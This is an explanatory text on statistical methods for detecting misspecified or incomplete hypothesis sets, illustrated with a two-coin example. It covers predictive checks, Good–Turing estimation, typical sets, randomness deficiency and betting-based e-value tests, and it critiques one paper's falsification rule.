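Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turned the contrast into a test. It has four steps:

1. Compute both posteriors from the data.
2. Measure how far apart their forecasts are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of draws from the same forecast with the similarity of draws from different forecasts.
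3. Take the average parameter values under the Bayesian posterior, simulate many new datasets from them, and repeat the first two steps on each. This shows how large the gap tends to be when the model is correct.
4. Reject the model if the real gap is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

They compare forecasts rather than posteriors because the PrO posterior seems to narrow more slowly even when the model is correct. In the two-coin example with 54 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian forecast is 0.80 and the PrO forecast is 0.54. If the coin being tossed were the 0.8 coin, the share of heads would typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.04, so a gap of 0.26 would be extremely rare.

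Liu and colleagues tried the test on three regression models, which treat a response as a function of an input plus random noise. In one case, the model was a straight line and the misspecified data came from a curve. When the model was wrong, the gap was far larger than the simulated gaps in all three cases. More data made the test more powerful. As the sample for one model grew from 100 to 10,000, the simulated gaps shrank but the gap for misspecified data stayed about the same. Varying the weight of the prior term from one eighth to eight times its normal value barely changed the results.

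The test gets weaker as the number of parameters rises. Liu and colleagues fitted sums of 5, 20 and 50 sine waves to data from a function that oscillates ever faster near zero, which no such sum can reproduce. With more parameters, the gap for the real data moved closer to the gaps for simulated data. The test still rejected the model with 50 parameters, but many applications use much larger models.

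The third step also takes a lot of computation for larger models, because the program has to recompute both posteriors for every simulated dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore could not run the formal test on their main application, a simulated seismic survey with 16 sensors, 256 travel times of seismic waves, and a map of the ground with 441 unknown wave speeds. Instead, they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. The maps looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. The Bayesian posterior was overconfident near the sensors, as expected, but in the centre it was less certain than the PrO posterior. A visual comparison gives no false-alarm rate, and the survey included only one kind of error.

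Even for the formal test, the guarantee on false alarms holds only for large samples and for models that are linear in their parameters, and the proof excludes the popular bell-shaped prior. The guarantee also depends on the gap shrinking slowly enough when the model is correct, which nobody has yet established. A rejection does not show which part of the model is wrong, but the user can use the PrO forecast instead, since it is already available.

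### Predicting without a true hypothesis

A Bayesian predictor can predict about as well as the best hypothesis in its set even if none of them is true. In the two-coin example, each coin starts with half the prior, so the predictor gives any whole sequence at least half the probability that the better coin gives it. Its total log loss is therefore never more than 1 bit above the better coin's, whatever the source.

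Vituri and Feder considered a predictor with a larger hypothesis set, containing every coin with a heads probability between 0.25 and 0.75. For a single forecast from a sample of about 1,000 tosses, allowing the real coin to have any heads probability raised the worst-case regret by only 0.2%. The regret depends largely on the size of the hypothesis set and only a little on the range of possible true sources.

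This result applies to predictors that may use forecasts from outside their set. Vituri and Feder also studied predictors that can only mix their own hypotheses, as a Bayesian predictor does. For the same coins, this restriction adds about 0.3 bits of loss in total, however long the sequence is. They proved that for a wide class of smooth models, the prior that is best in the worst case is also the one that would be best if the set contained the truth. Weighting the hypotheses differently would therefore not make the predictor safer by this standard.

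As with the two coins, a predictor can have a small regret and still have a large loss. If the real coin lands heads 90% of the time, the nearest hypothesis in this set is 0.75, and its loss over 1,000 tosses would be about 105 bits greater than that of the true probability.

Misspecification can make the expected regret negative. Vituri and Feder describe a source with memory that almost always repeats its previous symbol, so that a sequence is nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Both kinds of sequence are equally likely, so the best single coin for this source is a fair one, which loses 1 bit per toss. A Bayesian predictor that considers coins of every bias adapts to the sequence after a few tosses and does much better, so its expected regret is negative. This could never happen if the hypothesis set contained the true source, so a negative expected regret would prove misspecification.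 However, the predictor can't calculate its expected regret without knowing the true source.

### Probability for "none of the above"

Another approach keeps Bayesian updating but reserves some probability for hypotheses that nobody has listed. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this in *Scientific Inference* (1970), where he added a catch-all hypothesis that none of the formulated hypotheses is true. If the listed hypotheses fit the observations badly, the probability of the catch-all should rise, signalling that the predictor may need a new hypothesis.

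The main objection is that the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", has no likelihood. Updating requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" does not specify one. It includes a source that was certain to produce exactly the observed tosses, which gives them probability 1, and a source that could never have produced them, which gives them probability 0.

A designer can get around this by choosing a likelihood for the catch-all. For example, the catch-all could be a coin of unknown bias, with every heads probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The probability of a particular sequence with 54 heads in 100 tosses is then 1 / [101 × C(100, 54)], where C(100, 54) is the number of such sequences. Even if the catch-all starts with a probability of only 0.1%, after these tosses it is favoured over the 0.8 coin by about 6,600 to 1, so the alarm works for the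 fair coin.

But the catch-all is now an ordinary hypothesis, and the enlarged set still excludes some possibilities. It gives probability zero to a coin landing on its edge. It is also misspecified if the source strictly alternates between heads and tails. In that case the catch-all quickly becomes more probable than both coin hypotheses, but it keeps forecasting about one half for a perfectly predictable sequence. How useful a catch-all is depends on whether its designer guessed how the source would depart from the original hypotheses.

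Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, avoid the guess. Their open-minded Bayesianism represents the catch-all by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A new hypothesis splits off from the catch-all and takes some of its probability. Bayes' rule does not cover this step, so they add a second rule, which keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Data from before the split can then count for or against the new hypothesis. Suppose someone proposes the fair coin after the 100 tosses and gives it a prior of 10%, with 45% for each of the others. Those tosses put it ahead of the 0.8 coin by about 4 million to 1.

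The drawback is that the catch-all can no longer show when observations fall outside the explicit hypotheses. If it may contain any distribution, its likelihood can be anything from 0 to 1, so its posterior probability after any data can be anything from 0 to almost 1. Open-minded Bayesianism describes how to add a new hypothesis but not how to tell that one is needed.

### When the list of possibilities grows

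The economists Karni and Vierø studied a related problem in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013): what should happen to a person's beliefs when they become aware of possibilities that they had never considered? They start from assumptions about how the person's choices before and after the discovery fit together. From these they derive a rule for any two possibilities s and t that were already on the list:

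new probability of s / new probability of t = old probability of s / old probability of t.

Suppose a predictor gives heads 60% and tails 40%, and then learns that the coin can land on its edge. If it assigns 1% to the edge and keeps the ratio of heads to tails the same, heads falls to 59.4% and tails to 39.6%. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because existing possibilities give up probability to new ones, whereas in Bayesian updating the possibilities that the data rule out lose their probability to the surviving ones. In both cases, the original possibilities that remain keep their relative probabilities.

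Keeping the ratios is reasonable if the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, but sometimes it does. Suppose the predictor knows that the 0.8 coin is much thicker than the 0.2 coin. A landing on the edge is then evidence for the 0.8 coin, so the odds between the two should change. A defender of the rule can reply that the predictor first adds the edge to its list of outcomes, keeping the old ratios, and then updates on the landing in the ordinary Bayesian way. This works if the predictor can say how probable the landing was under each hypothesis, even though it had not considered that outcome before.

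The rule also does not specify how much probability the new possibility should receive. In later work (2017), Karni and Vierø extended the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe and who assign a probability to this prospect. But that probability is a personal belief, and the theory does not derive it from data.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind

Prijatelj and colleagues reserve probability for unknown observations by adding a symbol "?" to the known symbols in a forecast. A traditional forecast is then the special case in which "?" has probability zero. When observations fall into distinct kinds, a forecaster can use the data to choose a better probability for "?".

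The statistician I. J. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next item belongs to a new kind is

N₁ / N,

where N is the number of items so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

For example, a naturalist catches 100 moths of 12 species in a light trap. The counts are 40, 25, 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2, plus five species with a single moth each. Dividing the five species seen once by the 100 moths gives an estimated chance of about 5% that the next moth belongs to a new species. A predictor that considered only the 12 known species would put this chance at zero.

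If we pick one of the 100 moths at random and pretend it arrived last, it would have been a new species at that point only if no other moth in the sample shared its species. This is true of five of the 100 moths. If the order of arrival carries no information, the real last moth had the same chance of being new. The formula therefore estimates the chance for the hundredth moth. Because the chance of a new species falls slightly with each catch, the estimate is a little too high for the next moth on average, but by less than 1/N.

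Good's full method also adjusts the probabilities of the known kinds. It treats a kind that has appeared r times as if it had appeared (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ times, where Nᵣ is the number of kinds with r appearances. In the example, one species appeared twice and five appeared once, so each of those five counts as 2 × 1/5, or 0.4 moths instead of one. The adjustment is unreliable with so few species, and in practice statisticians smooth the counts first. Reverse Bayesianism would scale down the probabilities of all known species by the same factor, whereas the Good–Turing method typically reduces those of rare species proportionally more, because a species seen only once is often one that the naturalist was lucky to see at all.

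The method needs no list of the missing kinds and no assumption about how many there are, but it does assume that the items are independent draws from an unchanging source. A trap that ran only in June gives little information about the moths of September, and moths that arrive in swarms are not independent draws. Recording errors can also distort the result, since a single misspelt label looks like a species with one sighting. The estimate is also rough when N₁ is small. With three single sightings instead of five, the naturalist would have put the chance at 3%.

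The kinds also have to be broad enough for repeats to occur. If the naturalist instead recorded each moth's weight to a millionth of a gram, every value would probably be unique, so N₁ would equal N and the estimate would be 100%. Grouping the weights into ranges would solve this, but the estimate would then depend on the width of the ranges.

The estimate is less helpful for coin tosses. After 100 tosses with 54 heads and 46 tails, no outcome has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new outcome is zero. This is a reasonable approximation if the coin lands on its edge once in 6,000 tosses, but a predictor that assigned the edge a probability of exactly zero would again be unable to update when it came up. The method also cannot reveal that the coin is fair when the only hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.2 or 0.8, because heads and tails are both familiar outcomes and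 the hypotheses are wrong only about their frequencies.

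## Comparing noisy observations with what each hypothesis expects

A probabilistic hypothesis implies how large its log loss should be. If the 0.8 coin produced the tosses, the hypothesis would have an average loss of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy, H. If a fair coin produced them, the same hypothesis would have an average loss of 1.32 bits per toss. A predictor that compares the actual loss with the expected loss can tell that the hypothesis fits badly even if it has no better one.

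### The typical set

Information theorists call a sequence typical of a hypothesis if its log loss is close to the expected one. For a sequence x of t tosses and a tolerance of ε bits per toss, the condition is

t(H − ε) ≤ −log₂ P(x) ≤ t(H + ε).

A hypothesis's typical set contains the sequences whose average log loss per toss is within a chosen tolerance of the expected loss under that hypothesis. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, the log loss of a 100-toss sequence depends only on the number of tails. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits per toss, the typical set contains the sequences with 10 to 30 tails. The 0.8 coin produces one of these in 99.2% of runs, and a fair coin does so in about one run in 25,000. By symmetry, the typical set of a 0.2 coin contains the sequences with 10 to 30 heads. A result of 54 heads and 46 tails is in neither set, so a predictor with only these two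 hypotheses can rule out both.

The 0.8 coin's loss on a single toss has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, so its average loss over t tosses has a standard error of 0.8/√t. The gap of 0.6 bits between 1.32 and 0.72 is therefore 2.4 standard errors after 10 tosses and 7.5 after 100. Ten tosses are still rarely enough, because the predictor has to rule out both coins. If it accepts up to four tails for the 0.8 coin and up to four heads for the 0.2 coin, which keeps false alarms to 3%, only a five-five split fails both checks. A fair coin gives that split in 25% of runs.

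A larger hypothesis set does not raise the false-alarm rate. The alarm requires every hypothesis to fail its check, including the true one, so false alarms can't be more frequent than failures of the true hypothesis. However, a larger set makes the alarm less sensitive. For example, if the set also contained a 0.6 coin, the average loss over 100 fair tosses would be only 2 standard errors from its expected value under that hypothesis.

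The condition sets a lower limit on the loss as well as an upper one. One hundred heads in a row is the most probable sequence under the 0.8 coin, but its loss of 0.32 bits per toss is five standard errors below the expected loss. Prijatelj and colleagues call such data atypically probable, and take them as a sign that the hypothesis has the outcomes in the right order of probability but should make their probabilities differ more, as when the real coin lands heads 95% of the time. Atypically improbable data suggest instead that the hypothesis gives too much probability to the wrong outcomes. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to image models, which can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

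However, the typical-set check uses only the total loss. Suppose a hypothesis gives outcomes a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their losses are 1, 2 and 2 bits. If the real source produces a and b equally often and never produces c, the average loss is 1.5 bits, the same as the hypothesis predicts, so the check doesn't detect the mismatch.

### Comparing frequencies

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding's test avoids this problem by comparing the observed frequencies with the hypothesis Q directly. It rejects Q if

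D(observed frequencies‖Q) > η,

where η is a threshold. In the example with three outcomes, the relative entropy is 0.5 bits, so the test would notice the missing c.

The test needs no description of the alternative, and it loses little without one. According to *Robust Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Universal Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2017), no test whose false-alarm probability falls at the same exponential rate has a miss probability that falls faster. *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (2026) gives the best achievable exponential rate for misses as the relative entropy from the hypothesis to the true source. The relative entropy from the 0.8 coin to a fair one is 0.28 bits, so at a fixed false-alarm rate, after many tosses, each further toss cuts the chance of a miss by about 18%.

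These results apply to long sequences and do not specify a threshold for short ones. *Statistical Anomaly Detection via Composite Hypothesis Testing for Markov Models* (2017) describes how a program can find that threshold by simulation. The program generates many sequences from the hypothesis, computes the relative entropy for each, and sets the threshold η at, say, the value that only 1% of them exceed.

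### Probable exhaustive falsification

Prijatelj and colleagues use typical sets to extend their exact membership test to noisy data. The predictor rules out a hypothesis when the observations are atypical of it, and reports novelty once it has ruled out all of them. They call this probable exhaustive falsification. Two thresholds, p and q, with q no larger than p, define tolerances of −log₂ p and −log₂ q bits. In their illustration, p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, which gives tolerances of 0.51 and 0.74 bits. If the log loss is within 0.51 bits of its expected value under a hypothesis, the predictor verifies that hypothesis. If it is more than 0.74 bits away, the predictor rules the hypothesis out. In between, the hypothesis is undetermined and the predictor needs more observations.

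The paper's definition adds these tolerances once for the whole sequence (and lacks a minus sign in front of the entropy), but the proof of the main theorem on falsification multiplies them by the number of tosses. Neither version works for the two coins.

If the tolerance applies per toss, the fair coin's gap of 0.6 bits falls between 0.51 and 0.74, so in the long run both hypotheses remain undetermined. No sequence of heads and tails can rule out both coins with these settings, because it would need to contain both more than 56% tails and more than 56% heads.

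If the tolerance applies to the whole sequence, it is far too strict, because the total loss varies more as the sequence grows. After 100 tosses, a sequence passes for the 0.8 coin only if it has exactly 20 tails, which happens in 10% of runs with that coin. The predictor would report novelty in the other 90%. After 102 tosses, the expected number of tails is 20.4, so no sequence passes.

Prijatelj and colleagues also state the rule in terms of relative entropy, as in Hoeffding's test, with −log₂ q as the threshold. The example with three outcomes shows that this version can disagree with checking the typical set, although they describe the two as equivalent. For a fair coin, the relative entropy to either hypothesis is 0.32 bits per toss, so with a threshold of 0.74 the predictor never reports novelty. It would do so only if q were above 0.8.

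Adding up the relative entropy over the whole sequence makes the rule raise an alarm, but too readily. At 0.32 bits per toss, the fair coin's total exceeds 0.74 bits after three tosses. Three tosses can't split evenly, so only three heads or three tails trigger the alarm at that point. A fair coin produces one of these results in 25% of runs and the 0.8 coin in 52%, so the alarm is about twice as likely when the hypothesis set is correct.

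Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, show that with a constant threshold on the total, the false-alarm rate does not go to zero as sequences get longer. Their formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 31% for a threshold of 0.74 bits. They raise the threshold by (3/2) log₂ t after t tosses, to account for the bits needed to describe the sequence's length and its frequency of heads. The threshold then reaches 10.7 bits after 100 tosses. The fair coin's average total passes this rising threshold after 24 tosses, compared with three for the constant one.

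| Condition for keeping a coin after 100 tosses | Novelty reported when the coin is fair | Novelty reported when it is the 0.8 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss within 0.2 bits of the entropy | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Average loss within 0.74 bits of the entropy | never | never |
| Total loss within 0.74 bits of its expected value | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Total relative entropy up to 0.74 bits | over 99.9% | 32% |
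| Total relative entropy up to 10.7 bits | 99% | 0.01% |

These rates are for a single check after 100 tosses, and a predictor that checks after every toss has more opportunities for a false alarm.

Although p and q look like probabilities of being right, they only set a tolerance in bits. Ruling out every hypothesis by its own expectations is sound, as the first and last rows show, but the designer has to choose the tolerance from the error rates.

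Prijatelj and colleagues recognise that a predictor can also judge too early. After a single toss, the observed frequency of one outcome is 100%. The relative entropy to a fair-coin hypothesis is then 1 bit, so the predictor would reject that hypothesis even if it were true. They therefore prescribe a warm-up period that lasts until the predictor has observed H − q bits. This formula subtracts a probability from a number of bits, and for a fair coin with q = 0.6 it gives 0.4 bits, which is less than one toss provides. In practice, they advise waiting until the posterior of some hypothesis reaches p. With the two coins, the first toss already raises one posterior to 80%, above the p of 0.7, so the wait ends after one toss. A minimum number of tosses, chosen by simulation, would be safer.

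### What Theorem 12 establishes

Theorem 12 of the paper concerns how long a predictor needs to rule out a set that lacks the true source. It states that this waiting time has finite moments (its average, its average square and so on) and that these moments determine its distribution. For the expected waiting time t, the proof arrives at the bound

C(t) / (H + ε) ≤ t ≤ C(t) / (H − ε),

where C(t) is the expected log loss of a hypothesis on t observations. But for independent tosses, C(t) is just t times the expected loss per toss, c. The number of tosses then appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

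H − ε ≤ c ≤ H + ε.

This means the average loss is within the tolerance, which is the condition for not ruling out the hypothesis. It holds for every t or for none, so a user can't use it to work out how many tosses to collect.

The argument about moments has a similar gap. The proof shows that the log loss of a sequence of fixed length has finite moments, but it doesn't follow that the waiting time has finite moments too. With the proof's per-toss tolerance and q = 0.6, a predictor whose hypotheses are the two coins never rules out both, so its waiting time is infinite. Finite moments also don't always determine a distribution. For example, the lognormal distribution shares all its moments with other distributions.

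Dividing the evidence required by the relative entropy still gives a rough estimate of the number of observations needed. To collect 10 bits of evidence against the 0.8 coin, a predictor needs about 10/0.32, or 31, tosses of a fair coin, plus some extra because it doesn't know in advance that the better hypothesis is a fair coin. Prijatelj and colleagues report no experiment testing their procedure, though they promise to release a simulated example.

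### Sequences that fit too neatly

A fair-coin hypothesis gives every sequence of t tosses the same probability, 2⁻ᵗ. Every sequence, even 100 heads in a row, therefore has a log loss of exactly 1 bit per toss and is typical. The paper's illustration of p and q uses this hypothesis, so the atypical regions it shows contain no sequences.

Hoeffding's test would catch the 100 heads, but not a strict alternation of heads and tails, because each appears half the time. To detect the alternation, the predictor could count pairs of successive tosses. A fair coin should produce each of the four possible pairs a quarter of the time, whereas an alternating source produces only heads-tails and tails-heads. But a source that keeps repeating two heads and then two tails would pass this test, because it produces all four pairs equally often. Counting groups of three would expose it, but for any group length,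 some repeating pattern contains every group equally often. Each toss added to the group length also doubles the number of possible groups to count.

Randomness deficiency covers all patterns at once. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, define the deficiency of a sequence x under a hypothesis P as

d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

where K(x|P) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when given P. If a program of 100 bits can print 1,000 alternating tosses, their deficiency under a fair coin is 900 bits. Most sequences that a fair coin produces have no description much shorter than the sequence itself, so their deficiency is close to zero.

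The measure also bounds the probability of a false alarm. If P is the true source, the probability of a deficiency above c bits is at most 2⁻ᶜ, up to a constant factor that depends on the programming language. For 20 bits, 2⁻ᶜ is less than one in a million. The bound follows from Markov's inequality, because the average of 2 to the power d(x|P) under P is at most 1, up to the same constant factor.

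In the two-coin example, 100 fair tosses have a log loss of about 132 bits under the 0.8 coin and a shortest description of about 100 bits. The deficiency is the difference, about 32 bits, which is 100 times the relative entropy per toss. This one measure detects both wrong frequencies and hidden patterns. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a test that is universal in the sense that it falls short of any particular test by at most a constant number of bits.

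No program can compute the deficiency exactly, because none can always find the shortest description. A program can run all possible programs in parallel and record the shortest one found so far that prints the sequence. But a shorter program may still be running, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to know whether it will finish. Each time a shorter program prints the sequence, the estimate of the deficiency rises, and it can never fall. The predictor may eventually discover that a sequence is not random, but it can never confirm that no pattern remains. The constants are also a problem for short sequences, because they can be larger than the deficiency itself.

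A small deficiency alone doesn't make a hypothesis good, either, because any sequence has a deficiency of about zero under the hypothesis that this exact sequence was certain to occur. Vereshchagin and Shen therefore also require a good hypothesis to be simple. They show that some sequences fit no simple hypothesis, although random sampling from a simple source is very unlikely to produce such a sequence. So a predictor that has ruled out every hypothesis in its set can't be certain that a better simple one exists.

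Høst-Madsen and colleagues replace the shortest program with a universal coder, a compression method that adapts to the data without knowing the source. They call a sequence atypical if the universal coder describes it in fewer bits than the code designed for typical data. For images, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) similarly estimates complexity with an ordinary lossless compressor. The comparison must count every bit needed to decode the sequence, such as a marker for the method used, or too many sequences would look compressible.

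A practical compressor only finds the kinds of pattern it was built to find. For example, it would not shorten the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them. Chance will also cause some alarms. Høst-Madsen and colleagues give the example of a gambler's long winning streak, which may be due to fraud or luck. They don't count a lucky streak as an error, because casino security would want to look at it anyway. But it is a false alarm for a predictor that is testing whether its hypothesis set is wrong.

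### Simulating data from the whole model

Statisticians often check a Bayesian model as a whole instead of testing each hypothesis. George Box justified this in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) by distinguishing a model's posterior part, which is used to estimate unknown quantities, from its predictive part, which is used to criticise the model. Box (1982) added that Bayesian inference can't do the essential part of this criticism because its conclusions are conditional on the model. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, concluded that a posterior is appropriate only after the predictive check has failed to discredit the model.

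Box's prior predictive check has three steps:

1. Simulate many datasets by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from it.
2. Compute a chosen statistic, such as the number of heads, for each simulated dataset and for the real one.
3. Find the share of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a small one counts against the model.

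The result of the check can depend on the choice of statistic. With equal priors on the two coins, half the simulated runs of 100 tosses have about 20 heads and half have about 80. A real result of 54 heads is unlike any of them. If the statistic is the number of heads, the p-value is still about 0.5, because about half the simulated runs have more heads. If the statistic is the distance from 50 heads, the p-value is about 4 in a billion, because almost no simulated runs come that close to 50.

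A prior predictive check can also flag data when the hypothesis set contains the true hypothesis but the prior gives it too little probability. Suppose the prior gives 99% to a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and 1% to a coin with a 0.8 chance. If the real coin is the second one, a result of 80 heads in 100 flips has a p-value below 1%. A vague prior can prevent the check from flagging anything. If every heads probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so no count looks surprising.

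According to *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019), Donald Rubin replaced the prior with the posterior in 1984, partly because this was more practical for diagnosing models. The posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the data used to fit it. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, nearly all the posterior probability is on the 0.8 coin, so nearly all simulated runs have about 80 heads. Only about one in 65,000 has 54 or fewer, mostly from the 0.2 coin, so the check detects the misfit. But after exactly 50 heads, the posterior is split evenly between the coins and the p-value is again about 0.5. Using the distance from 50 heads as the test statistic would detect the misfit in both cases.

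The main objection is that the check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. A model with adjustable parameters can adapt to the feature being tested. If the model is a coin of unknown bias and the check counts heads, the simulated runs have about as many heads as the real run, whatever that number is, so the p-value is always near 0.5. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) warns that statistics related to a fitted parameter are less able to reveal a conflict. The number of switches between heads and tails is a better statistic here, because an alternating source switches 99 times in 100 tosses, whereas runs simulated from the fitted model switch about 50 times.

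Using the data twice also makes the p-values hard to interpret. If a model is correct, a calibrated p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5. An alarm set at 0.05 may therefore go off falsely in far fewer than 5% of cases, but also miss real misfits. Andrew Gelman, whose reply appears in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), does not consider this a problem, because he thinks a statistic that always passes reflects an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. This defence is reasonable for a statistician who looks at several plots and wants to improve a model, but less helpful for a program that must raise an alarm at a known error rate.

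One of the two main ways to restore calibration is to treat the p-value itself as a statistic, as Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) do in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*. They simulate datasets from the model, compute a posterior predictive p-value for each, and rank the observed data's p-value among them. This generally requires simulations within simulations.

The other way is to fit the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that such holdout checks are calibrated under standard conditions. Suppose the first 50 tosses give 40 heads and the next 50 give only 14. A model of a coin with unknown bias, fitted to all 100 tosses, reproduces the total of 54 heads. Fitted to the first half alone, it predicts about 39 heads in the second half, give or take 4, so the 14 heads clearly count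 against it. However, each step uses only half the data, which makes a small misfit harder to detect.

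## Betting against the whole hypothesis set

The typical-set check has a known false-alarm rate only if the predictor applies it once, after a preset number of tosses. Checking after every toss would be more useful when tosses arrive one by one, but with a tolerance of 0.2 bits per toss, both coins fail the check after the first toss whatever the outcome. A predictor that checks from the first toss therefore always reports novelty.

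Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the same problem in psychology. A researcher computes a p-value after every few participants and stops once it falls below 0.05. With most standard tests, the p-value will eventually fall that low even if there is no effect.

A predictor can use betting to check its hypothesis set safely and continuously. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the observations at odds that would give it no profit on average if any of its hypotheses were true. If it still makes a lot of money, that is evidence against the whole set.

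### Payoffs that limit false alarms

An e-variable E turns data into a payoff. The payoff is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 under every hypothesis P in the set:

Σ P(x) E(x) ≤ 1, summed over all possible data x.

A predictor can test its whole hypothesis set with a bet that costs 1, never has a negative payoff, and has an expected payoff of at most 1 if any of the hypotheses is true. Under each hypothesis, the probability of a payoff of 20 or more is then at most 1/20, because a higher probability would be enough to push the expected payoff above 1. More generally, by Markov's inequality, a predictor that reports novelty when the payoff reaches 1/α raises a false alarm with probability at most α.

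A predictor that checks repeatedly needs an e-process, which is a sequence of payoffs E₁, E₂, ... whose expected value is at most 1 under every hypothesis, whatever rule the predictor uses to decide when to stop. A separate e-variable for each toss is not enough. For example, a ticket that pays 1.25 for heads and nothing for tails is an e-variable, because its expected value is 1 under the 0.8 coin and 0.25 under the 0.2 coin. But if the predictor gets a new ticket with each toss and only the latest one counts, it can stop at the first head and always collect 1.25.

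With an e-process, the predictor can check the payoff after every observation. Under any hypothesis in the set, the probability that the payoff ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound is called Ville's inequality. If the probability were higher, stopping when the payoff first reached 1/α would give an expected payoff above 1, which the definition of an e-process rules out.

Ramdas and Wang also prove a converse, that any alarm whose total false-alarm probability stays below α is equivalent to an e-process that equals 0 before the alarm and 1/α afterwards. So if no e-process can detect that a source is outside the hypothesis set, no other method with the same false-alarm guarantee can.

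Exact membership tests are a special case. Let A be an event that is impossible under every hypothesis, such as the coin landing on its edge. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, point out that

E = ∞ × 1(A), where 1(A) is the indicator function of A,

is a valid e-variable, because an infinite payoff with probability zero contributes nothing to the expected value. A single landing on the edge therefore refutes the set at every α. The predictor could even collect 1 for all other outcomes, which makes this bet free. Larsson and colleagues prove that an infinite payoff is possible only if the real source gives some probability to an event that every hypothesis excludes.

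An infinite payoff is risky if the data contain recording errors. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) handles such errors by widening each hypothesis to include every distribution whose probability for any event differs from the hypothesis's by at most ε. If ε is 1%, the widened hypotheses allow the coin to land on its edge with probability up to 1%, so that outcome can pay at most 100. If the widened set overlaps with the similarly widened alternative, no useful test exists.

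### Two coins and a fair one

Suppose the predictor bets on a single toss, with a payoff of a for heads and b for tails. For the two coins, this is an e-variable if

0.8a + 0.2b ≤ 1 and 0.2a + 0.8b ≤ 1.

Adding these conditions and dividing by 2 gives 0.5a + 0.5b ≤ 1, so the expected payoff is also at most 1 for a fair coin. No bet on a single toss can show that the coin is fair rather than one of the two, because one toss of a fair coin has the same odds as one toss of a coin picked at random from the two.

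A coin with a heads probability of 0.9 is not a mixture of the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, so the predictor can bet against the set with a bet that returns 1.125 times the stake on heads and 0.5 times on tails. The expected return is 1 times the stake under the 0.8 coin, 0.625 under the 0.2 coin and 1.06 under the real 0.9 coin. PrO posteriors can reveal the fair coin, which betting misses, but not the 0.9 coin.

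The fair coin does become detectable when the predictor bets on two tosses at once. Both hypotheses give two equal tosses a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whereas a fair coin gives them a probability of 0.5. The predictor can therefore use these payoffs:

- 0.5/0.68 = 0.735 if the tosses are equal
- 0.5/0.32 = 1.5625 if they differ

The expected payoff is 1 under both hypotheses and 1.149 under the fair coin. If the predictor stakes its whole wealth on each new pair, the payoffs multiply, so their average logarithm determines how fast the wealth grows. When the coin is fair, the wealth grows by 0.069 nats per pair (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). At that rate, the wealth takes about 43 pairs, or 86 tosses, to grow twentyfold.

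The predictor could instead choose a bet that pays 3.125 when the two tosses differ and nothing when they match. The expected payoff under the fair coin would rise to 1.56, but the predictor would lose all its wealth on the first matching pair. This is why designers of e-variables usually maximise the expected logarithm of the payoff rather than the expected payoff.

The pair bet is valid only if the predictor waits until a pair is complete before deciding whether to stop. Suppose it instead calls off the bet if the first toss is heads and otherwise waits for the second. Under the 0.8 coin, a first toss of tails makes unequal tosses likely, so the expected payoff is then 0.8 × 1.5625 + 0.2 × 0.735 = 1.40. The overall expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.40 = 1.08, which exceeds 1 and so breaks the rule.

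### A separate game against each hypothesis

The predictor can check after every toss by playing two betting games at once. In the game against the 0.8 coin, each head multiplies its wealth by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each tail by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This game is fair if the 0.8 coin is real, because 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. In the game against the 0.2 coin, the two multipliers are swapped. The predictor reports the lower of the two wealths. If either coin is real, the lower wealth never exceeds the wealth in the game against that coin, which has an expected value of 1 whatever rule the predictor uses to decide when to stop. The lower wealth is therefore an e-process.

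After t tosses in which heads and tails differ in number by d, it equals

1.25ᵗ / 2ᵈ.

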